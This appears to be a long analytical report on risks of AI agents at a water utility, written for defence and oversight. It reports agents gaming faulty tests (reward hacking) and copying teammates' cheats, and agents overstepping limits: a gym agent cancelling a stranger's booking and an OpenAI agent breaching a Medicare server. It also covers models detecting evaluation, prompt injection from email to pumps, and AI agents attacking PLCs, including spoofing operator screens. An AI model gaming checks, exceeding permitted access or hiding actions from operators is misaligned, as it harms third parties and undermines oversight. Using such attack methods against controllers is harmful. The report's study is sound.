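In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

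Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each agent's work and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it also cheated. Honest solutions always failed the faulty test, so a cheat showed other agents a method that worked and also suggested that the group tolerated cheating. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came before the system had accepted a cheat.

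Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after that to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

Group size by itself made almost no difference. When the record was empty, none of the 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of the 159 agents in teams of 256 did. Cheating depended on whether an agent could see a cheat, and also on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

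All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat, so the rates may not carry over to maintenance work, though the mechanism plausibly could. Suppose the utility adds a scheduling agent that closes work orders, and an automatic check accepts any order with its inspection field filled in. If one agent fills in the field without an inspection and the others can read its accepted orders, they may learn to do the same. This could happen without an outsider, and testing each agent alone would probably not reveal it. Checking closed orders against the crews' records would remove the reward for the shortcut.

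### Do permissions matter more than numbers?

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still argue that the number of tools is the wrong measure of risk. A single tool that runs any command on a computer can read files, send data and delete records, while forty tools that only look up public information can do none of this. On this view, a utility should limit what each tool may do and disregard the number of tools.

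Much of the literature links risk to which tools an agent can use and what it is permitted to do with them, rather than to the number of tools. Kim and colleagues rate an agent's tools by whether they form a known set or can come from anywhere, not by how many there are. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) cites several studies that trace successful injections to weak control of permissions. A company also can't count on its agent to leave a dangerous permission unused. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), more than 90 percent of attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded when the agents chose their actions step by step. Newer models resist injection much better, but an attacker can't misuse a permission the agent doesn't have, whichever model it runs on.

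*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 370 of 1,360 MCP servers (27.2 percent) had at least one tool that could form part of a data-stealing chain. By that study's criteria, a company could connect any number of the other 990 servers without creating such a chain.

The sceptic is right that, on any single path, whether an attack does serious harm depends far more on what the tools may do than on how many others the agent has. The argument is weaker when tools are combined, because companies usually grant permissions one tool at a time. The agent needs to read the mailbox and the sensor history, and to send email. Each permission is reasonable and as narrow as its job allows, but together they let an attacker use the false notice to extract a month of readings. Meta accordingly presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege.

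Narrower permissions would have reduced what each Salesforce customer lost through Drift, but they would not have made the theft of Drift's tokens less likely. The more such suppliers a company has, the more likely it is that at least one of them will have its tokens stolen.

The utility could act on both by dividing its seven tools between two agents, without giving any up. The first would have the mailbox, the document store and the vendor portal. The second would have the sensor history, email, work orders and pump proposals, and would take requests only from staff. The first agent would have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 paths, all ending at the vendor portal. The second would have none, because no outside text would reach it. The total number of paths would fall from 36 to 6.

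The division works only while the agents are kept separate. If the first agent could pass its mail summary straight to the second, outside text would reach the work orders again, and most of the old paths would return. A supervisor would therefore have to read the summary and decide what to ask the second agent to do, which would take time on every job. The second agent would also lose access to the pump manuals, unless the utility moved them to a separate store that contractors can't write to.

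## Whether an attack on office systems reaches physical equipment

The false notice in the pump vendor's name can cause the water utility to lose a month of sensor readings, but a damaged pump or a town without water would be much worse. AI could help an attacker cause such harm in two ways, which people often discuss as one. An attacker can run AI agents to break into the utility and find a route to its controllers. Or an attacker can use indirect prompt injection to take over the agent the utility installed and exploit the access the utility gave it.

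| | An attacker's agent | A hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The attacker | The utility |
| Access at the start | None, or a machine the attacker has already broken into | The mailbox, the sensor history and the agent's other tools |
| Whose orders it follows | The attacker's, given directly | The supervisor's, until an outsider's text misleads the model |
| What the utility can change | Its networks, passwords and controllers | The same, plus the agent's tools, permissions and policy |

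A defence against attackers who hijack a company's maintenance agent can be useless against attackers who run their own agent. Training a model to ignore instructions in emails protects the maintenance agent, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who instructs the model directly as its user. The model then has to refuse to help with the attack, and the attacker can look for another model that will. Taking a PLC off the internet keeps out many of the agents that attackers run, but a hijacked maintenance agent can still affect the pump if an operator acts on its proposals.

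### From an email to a pump

Suppose the false notice is an email that contains an instruction to run pump 3 at 100 percent speed. The email arrives at level 5 of the Purdue model, and the pump is at level 0. The email causes damage only if every barrier between those levels fails.

| Level | Barrier | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The mail filter | The notice looks like ordinary service mail |
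| 4 | The agent has to retrieve the notice | A supervisor asks about pump 3 |
| 4 | The model has to follow it | The model takes the notice for part of its task |
| 4 | The policy has to allow the proposal | The utility has no rule about where a speed may come from |
| Between 4 and 3 | The firewall or one-way link, and the agent's lack of plant credentials | A person carries the value across |
| 2 | The operator has to enter the speed | The operator trusts the proposal |
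| 2 and 1 | The control screen and the PLC have to accept it | The speed is within their limits |
| 0 | An independent pressure switch | The switch fails, or the damage doesn't involve high pressure |

The network boundary between levels 4 and 3 works as designed throughout this sequence. The operator enters the number under a valid login, so the control system receives an ordinary change from an authorised person. A work order can reach the pump even more directly, because a crew can drive to the river station and change the pump's speed there.

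If the agent had the eighth tool, which writes settings into the control system, it would no longer need a person to transfer the value. Engineers might place a broker between the office and the plant and add one firewall rule allowing the agent's server, but no other office machine, to contact it. The broker would pass accepted settings to the SCADA system, which would send them to the PLC. If the false notice led the agent to request 100 percent, the request would carry valid credentials, and the firewall would let it through because it came from the agent's server and was addressed to the broker.

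An auditor would find the network segmentation intact in the sense that the other office computers still couldn't reach the plant. Segmentation controls which machines may communicate, but not whose text led a machine to send a message. Good segmentation removes many other routes of attack, so a larger share of a utility's remaining risk comes from the connections it has approved. The broker could still refuse a value of 100 percent if engineers had set a lower maximum.

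The chance that one such notice causes damage is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(damage) = P(agent follows it) × P(operator enters the speed) × P(the speed is dangerous and takes effect) × P(protection fails)

Each factor assumes that the earlier barriers have failed. With invented values of 2, 50, 30 and 1 percent, the result is 0.003 percent. Removing the operator would only double it, because this operator accepts half the bad proposals. Removing the pressure switch would multiply it by 100. But the switch protects only against high pressure. If the danger is a worn bearing that fails at full speed, the last factor is close to 1, and the operator matters much more.

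### A boiler at home

*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi et al., 2025) gives direct evidence that text in an office-style message can lead a hijacked agent to operate physical equipment. In its demonstration, calendar invitations led an assistant to operate devices in a home, including a boiler. The attackers did not have to break into the boiler or learn how its electronics worked, because the assistant already had a tool for operating it.

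The home boiler example is weaker evidence about an industrial plant. A resident usually connects the assistant straight to the device, so a command doesn't have to cross a boundary like the one between office and plant systems (levels 4 and 3), and no operator has to enter it. A home boiler has a thermostat and safety cut-outs, but a plant also has control logic that responds to the state of the whole process and staff who watch alarms. One command is enough to turn on a boiler, but harming an industrial process may require several values to be wrong at once and to stay wrong.

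These differences depend on how engineers build the plant. The eighth tool would make the maintenance agent more like the home assistant, since a plain request such as "run pump 3 at 100 percent" would go straight to a tool that can carry it out. The broker's limits, the PLC and the pressure switch would then have to provide the protection that had come from the operator.

### PLCBench

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an attacker's AI agents can turn access to a programmable logic controller (PLC) into a lasting physical effect. The test starts when the attacker can already reach the PLC over the network, so it covers only the last part of the route from an office to physical equipment.

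The researchers used four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers. Each controlled four processes in turn: the level in a tank, the temperature of a heated process, both level and temperature in a vessel, and a set of four connected tanks. The PLCs were real, but a computer simulated the processes, sending sensor values to the PLC and reading back its commands. Five models tried each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

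Each agent received the PLC's address, a description of the process, a harmful condition to bring about, and some live readings. It had 100 actions and one hour to work out which protocol the PLC used and where the PLC stored its values. Fixed rules then scored the run using network and process records, not the agent's own account.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
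| Start | 240 | |
| Found the PLC's service | 191 | 79.6% |
| Read valid data from it | 142 | 74.3% |
| Wrote a value that the PLC accepted | 141 | 99.3% |
| Wrote a value that the control loop uses | 137 | 97.2% |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 | 83.9% |
| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 | 65.2% |

Agents succeeded in 75 of the 240 runs (31.3 percent). In another 62, an agent changed a value that the control loop uses but did not hold the process in the harmful condition. A PLC may overwrite a planted value the next time it runs through its logic. If an attacker writes "stop" to a pump whose tank is nearly empty, for example, the PLC may restart it almost at once. Even if the process responds, protective logic may reverse the change. A report that an attacker "wrote to a controller" is therefore not evidence of physical harm.

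However, the controllers' resistance depended heavily on which model was attacking. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and at least once on every combination of PLC and process. In 40 runs it changed a value that the control loop uses, and in 38 of those it caused the harmful condition. The other four models together got that far in 97 runs and caused the harmful condition in 37. A utility shouldn't count on its control logic to defeat a capable attacker just because most of the agents in this test failed.

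The controller's protective limits also missed some harmful conditions. In the single-tank process, a level above 85 percent was harmful, but high-level protection started only at 90 percent. Agents held the level in the harmful range in 25 of the 34 runs in which they had changed a relevant value. With the four connected tanks, agents had to keep one tank very full and another about half full, and they did so in 11 of 33. Zhou and colleagues recommend safety systems that protect against dangerous combinations of values as well as extreme individual values, and that don't rely on values an attacker can change.

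The researchers did not test a hijacked agent, but two further experiments are relevant to one. When they replaced the four manufacturers' interfaces with a single common one on a software PLC, all 60 runs changed a value that the control loop uses, compared with 57 percent of runs on the physical PLCs. When they gave agents more detailed readings from the process, the share of runs that achieved the harmful condition, among those that had changed a relevant value, rose from 44.2 to 64.0 percent.

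The maintenance agent's eighth tool would remove the first difficulty by handling communication with the PLC. Detailed sensor data would reduce the second. But successful runs in PLCBench took a median of 42 actions to reach the harmful condition, and the agent adjusted its approach as readings came in. A hijacked agent would have to pursue the attacker's goal through a similar series of steps, while the utility's policy checked each one. The attacker who wrote the email couldn't see the readings or correct the agent along the way. A single excessive speed setting is therefore more plausible than a carefully managed attack on several tanks.

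The simulated processes had no operators to respond and no equipment to damage, and the researchers deliberately left the PLCs writable. They didn't test their proposed defences. The 31.3 percent success rate is therefore not an estimate for attacks on a working plant, where real protection could lower the rate and newer models could raise it.

### The Booz Allen trial

The US firm Booz Allen tested more of the route, again with agents acting for an attacker. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that stood in for a manufacturing plant. Its separate network zones contained hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The testers told the models where the network's subdivisions began and ended, but gave them no engineering documents or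 industrial guidance.

The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it, which was the physical movement Townsend reported. The trial's rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before any physical action.

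Firewalls, network separation and monitoring software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start in one run. But the models often found another way around these defences. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have. The main change was speed, since one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

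In the SCADA test, a model found a gateway with live, authenticated sessions to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Whoever controlled the gateway could use all 14 sessions without logging in to each device. The attacker in the test was an outside agent, but an approved connection for the maintenance agent can create a similar danger. If the utility's broker used such a gateway and accepted any request from the agent, a tool intended for pump 3 could expose every pump station.

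The model also identified that it could send commands while making the operators' screens show something else. An operator who checks the maintenance agent's proposal against the control screen is relying on a display that an attacker inside the plant network might have altered.

The trial shows that current models can complete each of these tasks in a realistic setting, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they would succeed elsewhere. Achieving eight objectives doesn't establish a success rate over many attempts, and the 16 minutes come from one run. Default passwords also made the laboratory easier to attack than a well-maintained plant, though many real plants have the same weakness.

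Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises its industrial security services, and its press release about AI-powered attacks promotes its own product, Vellox Labs Guile, as part of the solution. This is a reason to want independent replication, especially of the speed. The broad finding is easier to accept because PLCBench, a university study, found that agents could get from network access to a harmful process condition.

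### Adapting an exploit to a controller

The security company Forescout examined how attackers could use AI for a harder technical task. Its researchers had already written an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for one model of WAGO controller. They asked Claude to help adapt it to a similar model with the same known flaw. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that water utilities are among the users of these controllers.

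Claude and the researchers ran their own code on the second controller without a password. The final stage cost $535.74 in model access over 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread across several days. This cost excludes the earlier stages and the researchers' time. The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 after several failed sessions. Throughout, they steered the model away from dead ends, corrected false leads and supplied details it needed about the controller's software.

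Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, so the experiment doesn't show that AI has made such attacks easy. The more worrying result is that Claude produced two working variants within 12 minutes once the main problem was solved. If stronger models need less help with the difficult part, an attacker could adapt one exploit to many types of controller. The experiment did not test the several stronger models Anthropic has released since Opus 4.6.

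The researchers then asked Claude to extend the exploit so that an attacker could control the controller remotely. One of its attempts wrote to the wrong area of memory and permanently disabled the device. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records the loss. The hardware was the researchers' own test device, so no working plant was damaged.

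The experiment shows that an agent can break equipment by mistake while doing what its user asked. Forescout thinks an authorised agent taking a wrong action on a physical system is a more immediate risk than an agent deciding by itself to attack a controller. The experiment only partly supports this, because writing exploits is far riskier for a controller than changing a pump's speed within limits. But a maintenance agent with permission to update controller software could make a similar mistake without any attacker involved.

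### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers already use AI against industrial targets. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, describes attackers who use AI to write scripts that resemble legitimate monitoring tools. The attackers search for poorly protected controllers that are reachable from the internet, then read and write data on them. The agencies describe this as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. PLCBench shows why the writes alone don't establish that any process was harmed.

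In May, the industrial security company Dragos reported an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations. According to Pogorelec, the attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks, and the AI identified a water-sector management interface as a possible route from the office network to industrial systems. There was no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. Here too, the attacker was running the AI rather than taking over an agent that belonged to the victims.

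Attackers have caused physical disruption without hijacking an AI agent. Pogorelec reports that in the six months to October, attacks on water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states led to lost pressure and flooding, and an attack put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days.

In January 2026, CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, published a report on an incident in the energy sector on 29 December 2025. Zhou and colleagues cite the incident as a recent example of destructive activity that involved both IT systems and industrial devices. The attackers did not need to hijack an AI agent, so a utility that removed its maintenance agent would still have to protect the routes that such attackers use.

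Much of the advice from the five agencies would help against both threats. They recommend a buffer zone between office and industrial networks, one-way gateways for historian data where appropriate, write protection on controllers, and a limit on which workstations may program them. If an attacker used the maintenance agent to get into an office computer, these measures would make it harder to get from there to the industrial equipment.

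The agencies tell operators to verify that there is no unauthorised routing between corporate and industrial networks, but this check would miss the eighth tool's connection because the utility authorised it. Reviewers would also have to list the authorised connections, find out which of them can carry a command, and ask who can influence the program at the office end.

The two threats can also combine. The agencies suggest treating a configuration change as suspicious if it has no matching work order, but the maintenance agent can create work orders. An attacker who had reached the plant network by other means could use a false email to make the agent create an order that seemed to explain the change. The change would then no longer look suspicious, even though the agent had done nothing to the plant's equipment. The utility could prevent this by counting only work orders that a named engineer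 has approved.

### Evidence about an operator's own agent

These industrial cases involve attackers who used AI, researchers who tested such attacks, or attackers who did not need a hijacked agent. In none of them is an operator's own agent confirmed to have caused a physical effect at a plant. The evidence that a hijacked agent can operate physical equipment is the demonstration in a home.

This leaves open whether such an incident has happened at an industrial site. An investigator might not recognise one, because the control system would record only that an operator made a change. To connect that change with an email, the investigator would need records from both the office and the plant, and a reason to compare them.

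For many utilities, an attacker's agent is the more urgent threat, because exposed controllers and default passwords give it a direct route. The hijacked agent becomes more important once a utility closes those routes and then connects an agent to the control system. To test that connection without endangering a pump, the utility could connect a copy of the maintenance agent to a spare PLC that controls a simulated pump, then give the agent the false notice. As in PLCBench, it could record how far the attack got: whether the agent requested the speed, whether the broker accepted it, whether the PLC kept it, and whether the simulated pressure stayed high long enough to do damage.

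## Whether testing and human approval catch harmful actions in time

A trial with a spare PLC and the false notice would show the water utility how its maintenance agent behaves under attack. It would not show whether the agent does something unwanted when every email is genuine. Two incidents in Australia in 2026 involved no attacker.

### The gym and the Medicare portal

Andrew Bird, who runs an AI company in Melbourne, asked an agent to book him into a busy pilates class. He used OpenClaw, a program that lets people instruct agents through WhatsApp, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Tidy (2026) reports in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* that the agent found a way to book classes months ahead, against the gym's rules. Bird then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class, where he was fourth. The agent tried cancelling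 the first person's place on the list. The gym's software allowed it, and Bird moved up to third.

To answer Bird's question, the agent experimented on a stranger's booking. Bird learned of this because the agent told him. He asked it to restore the booking, but it could not, so he had it write a security report for the gym. The incident happened in April and became public in August. The details come from Bird and the agent's messages, and Bird has since deleted his blog post about the incident. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention.

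The Medicare case took much longer to come to light. OpenAI's research team had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. On 19 June it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found it could run commands on the server without logging in, and used this to read parts of the server's program files and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

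OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips, and government staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security says other organisations should assume they can't see such behaviour either unless they monitor what their agents do. The 54-day delay supports this advice, although his company has an interest in giving it.

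Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be following an instruction that an attacker planted, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it does not currently see the latter in practice. The agent may also be overeager and do more than the user would approve to finish the task, or it may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. In one case from the company's records, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest-looking name.

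The maintenance agent could easily make the same mistake. If pump 3 has two open work orders and a supervisor tells the agent to cancel the old one, it might cancel the wrong one, which was to inspect the worn impeller. An attack success rate would not count this error, because nobody attacked. The assumption that harm requires an attacker therefore fails in the office as well as in the plant, where safety engineers never made it.

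### Why a test result expires

Testing had given some warning of the gym incident. Anthropic described overeager behaviour in its system card for Opus 4.6, the model Bird's agent used. But the cancellation also depended on a missing check in the gym's software, which Anthropic's testers had no reason to know about. Testing a model can reveal a tendency without showing what the model will do once someone connects it to a particular system.

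Even a test with the utility's own seven tools would go out of date as the supplier updates the model, vendors change the tools and rewrite their descriptions, and the utility's staff adjust permissions. If the model changes four times a year, each tool twice a year, and the permissions every month, there are 30 changes a year, or about one every 12 days. An annual test would therefore describe the agent accurately for less than two weeks.

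The connected data changes even faster. During a test, an agent asked about pump 3 might retrieve the manual and one message about noise. Asked the same question six months later, it might also retrieve a contractor's suggestion to run the pump faster for a day, and pass this on as its own proposal. The agent's action would differ from the one in the test even though the model, the tools and the request were the same.

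The agent's action can also vary at random when the inputs are identical. If the agent proposes a dangerous speed on average once in 1,000 requests, testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once. At 20 such requests a day, the agent would make the error about every 50 days.

The utility should repeat the tests after every change, as is normal in software development. Thirty changes a year would then require 90,000 runs. A computer can do that with simulated tools, but no operator could take part in so many, so the tests would leave out the person whose judgement the utility relies on. Published research has a similar gap. Baek and colleagues examined 11 security benchmarks and 22 studies of attacks on agents, and found that they covered threats that develop over a long time or involve the person working with the agent less than other threats.

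A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model detected when it was under evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, and utilities can't count on monitoring to catch what tests miss.

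### The case for asking a person

Human approval avoids the problem of outdated tests because the reviewer judges a real action against the system's current state. The reviewer can stop a harmful action whether the cause is an attacker's email, a misunderstanding or a flaw in the model. The reviewer may also know something the agent can't learn from its tools, such as that a crew is working at the river station today.

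After the gym incident, ASD recommended that people review and approve agents' actions, especially where other companies' services or other people are involved. Approval might well have worked in that case, because Bird says he never intended to cancel anyone's place and could have refused if the agent had asked him plainly. A prompt that showed only a command and a booking number would have been less useful.

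Approval matters most for actions that nobody can undo. In its July notice on the OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face, ASD also advises organisations to log agents' actions, so that they can reverse them where necessary, and to keep a way to halt the agents. Those measures limit the damage from a mistaken email or work order, but they would not have restored the stranger's place on the waiting list.

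### How often reviewers notice

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurement of human approval. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

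Anthropic's automatic checker, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). Testers refused only six of the 116 that it missed, so using both would have caught only 943. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, so the commands that got past the checker were evidently harder for people to spot too.

Anthropic published these figures while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, with nothing at stake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is consistent with the experiment only if careful reviewers do much better than hurried ones, which the experiment did not test.

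People outside the software industry also approve many actions they did not request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, with no attacker involved. The 34 participants who reviewed every action approved 96 of the 238 unrequested ones they saw (40.3 percent). Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 let it read private messages.

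Another 35 participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions (66.8 percent). In this group, 60 percent of all unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40 percent among people who reviewed everything. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomized. It still gives the utility a reason to decide in advance which actions its agent may never take, instead of leaving most decisions until the agent asks.

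### What the reviewer gets to see

Reviewers do better when they have more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested cases in which an action can look harmless because the problem arose several steps earlier, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice records into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the records the user wanted to withhold.

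Eighty volunteers each judged six harmful and six harmless requests, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

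Giving reviewers more facts produced most of the improvement. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95 percent interval that includes zero. When the harm depended on a connection across several steps, reviewers with either of the two fullest displays approved seven of 30 harmful requests.

Half the requests in this experiment were harmful, a far higher share than a utility would normally see. Suppose five of every 1,000 pump proposals are dangerous, and operators perform as well as the volunteers who used the best display. They would stop about four of the five dangerous proposals but also refuse about 141 safe ones. Operators would soon learn that most of their refusals were mistakes, and would probably start approving more proposals, including dangerous ones. This may partly explain why Claude Code users approve 97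 percent of permission requests, though most of those requests are probably safe.

The source of the facts an approver sees matters, as well as their number. A maintenance agent that proposes 85 percent speed can explain that the motor is drawing more current and that, according to the manual, this suggests a worn impeller. If it had read pump 2's data by mistake, its explanation would be just as fluent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6 percent noticed an attack. In some tasks, technical experts did worse than other participants because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. The effective warnings interrupted the task and made checking easy.

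Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the checker to allow a bad action. In tests on overeager actions, the checker did worse when it also received the explanations and tool results. Without them, it still missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions, often because it treated an earlier remark by the user as permission for something broader.

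By contrast, the operator at the utility sees a proposal written by the agent. The utility could improve this by showing the pump's readings from the plant's system beside the proposal, as Hossain and colleagues did with facts from a separate recorder.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, distinguishes refusing one action from ruling out every way of reaching the same result. The Medicare agent went to a different government agency's website after the first one blocked it. If an operator refused to run pump 3 at full speed, the maintenance agent might create a work order for a crew to do it. The utility would need a rule against requesting a refused setting through another tool.

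### Too many requests, too little time

Many users avoid reviewing requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do to the files.

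A control room could reach its limit with far fewer requests. If an agent made one proposal an hour for each of 50 pumps, and an operator took 38.6 seconds to review each proposal (the median with a full log), the reviews would take 32 minutes of every hour. The operator also has to handle alarms, and if a burst pipe set off 60 of them in ten minutes, there would be ten seconds for each and no time for the agent's proposals. A wrong proposal is most likely to be approved at such a moment, when the agent's data may also be unusual.

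An operator who needs half a minute to read a proposal is also too slow to approve a response to a pressure spike that damages a pipe in seconds. This delay, like the model's own, matters much less for slower decisions, such as setting the pump's speed for the next few hours.

The utility can partly control how many requests its operator has to review. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code submits for approval and 3 percent of its requests for individual permissions. Some of the rejected plans must have been matters of taste more than danger, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few meaningful decisions than to many small ones. The utility could let its agent search and draft freely, and require the operator's approval only for changes to the pumps.

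None of these experiments involved control-room operators. Operators may be less prone than paid testers to automation bias (trusting an automated system too much and checking it too little) because they know the equipment and are accountable for the result. But they also work long shifts with a system that is nearly always right, and Anthropic's testers did worst under those conditions. The utility therefore can't assume that its operators would catch either 14 percent or 76 percent of bad proposals.

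### An analysis of the pump proposal

Safety engineers can look for failures without knowing such rates. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as intended. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous system states, that could lead to them. They then diagram what each controller controls and what information it receives, and consider how each control action could be unsafe.

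In the maintenance agent example, one loss is that customers have no water, and one hazard is that pump 3 runs at a speed that doesn't suit the current condition of the pump, the pipes or the reservoir.

The agent proposes a pump speed, and the operator accepts or refuses it. The SCADA system then passes the operator's setting to the PLC, which drives the pump. The operator gets live readings and calls from crews, while the agent gets a copy of the sensor history, along with mail and documents. A diagram of these connections shows that the agent can't see whether a valve is open, and that no tool reports whether the operator accepted its last proposal.

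STPA then asks how an action could be unsafe in four ways. Each one leads to a safeguard here.

| Kind of unsafe action | How it could happen | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The copied sensor history stops updating, so the agent misses the rising motor current and proposes no reduction | A simple program warns the operator if the copy is over 30 minutes old or the current passes a limit |
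| Wrongly given | A crew has half closed a valve, and the agent, which can't see this, proposes 85 percent | The proposal screen reads valve positions from the plant's own system and holds any proposal that conflicts with them |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The operator accepts a morning proposal in the afternoon, after a crew has begun work on the pipe | Each proposal expires after 30 minutes and lists any step that must come first |
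| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A temporary reduction stays in place for weeks after the repair, and the reservoir runs low | Each temporary speed has an end time, when the operator must renew it or restore the old one |

A test of the model alone could miss all four failures. In the valve example, the model might read every document correctly and give a speed that matches the manual, so a tester would mark its answer as right. The morning proposal was also right when the agent made it. The temporary speed causes trouble after the model has finished, because nobody is responsible for ending it. These failures come from missing information and from how people and programs work together, so they contradict the assumption that testers can judge a model apart from its surroundings.

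The analysis also treats the operator as a controller whose approval can go wrong in the same four ways. An operator might never see a proposal, accept a bad one, accept a good one too late, or forget to reverse one after accepting it. Giving the agent direct control through the eighth tool would remove those errors, but it would also remove the operator's chance to catch the agent's errors. The utility would have to redo the analysis before installing that tool.

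STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, so the utility can't use it to find out whether the sensor copy will fail once a day or once in ten years, or how much each safeguard would reduce the risk. An operator might renew a temporary speed as automatically as Anthropic's testers approved commands. The result also depends on who takes part, because an analyst who doesn't know that crews half close valves won't consider that case.

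To measure how often its operators catch wrong proposals, the utility could mix some into ordinary ones on a training simulator without saying which are wrong. If one in 200 were wrong, operators would have to review 6,000 proposals to see 30 wrong ones. At 38.6 seconds per proposal, the reviews would take about 64 hours, or one day each for a team of eight.
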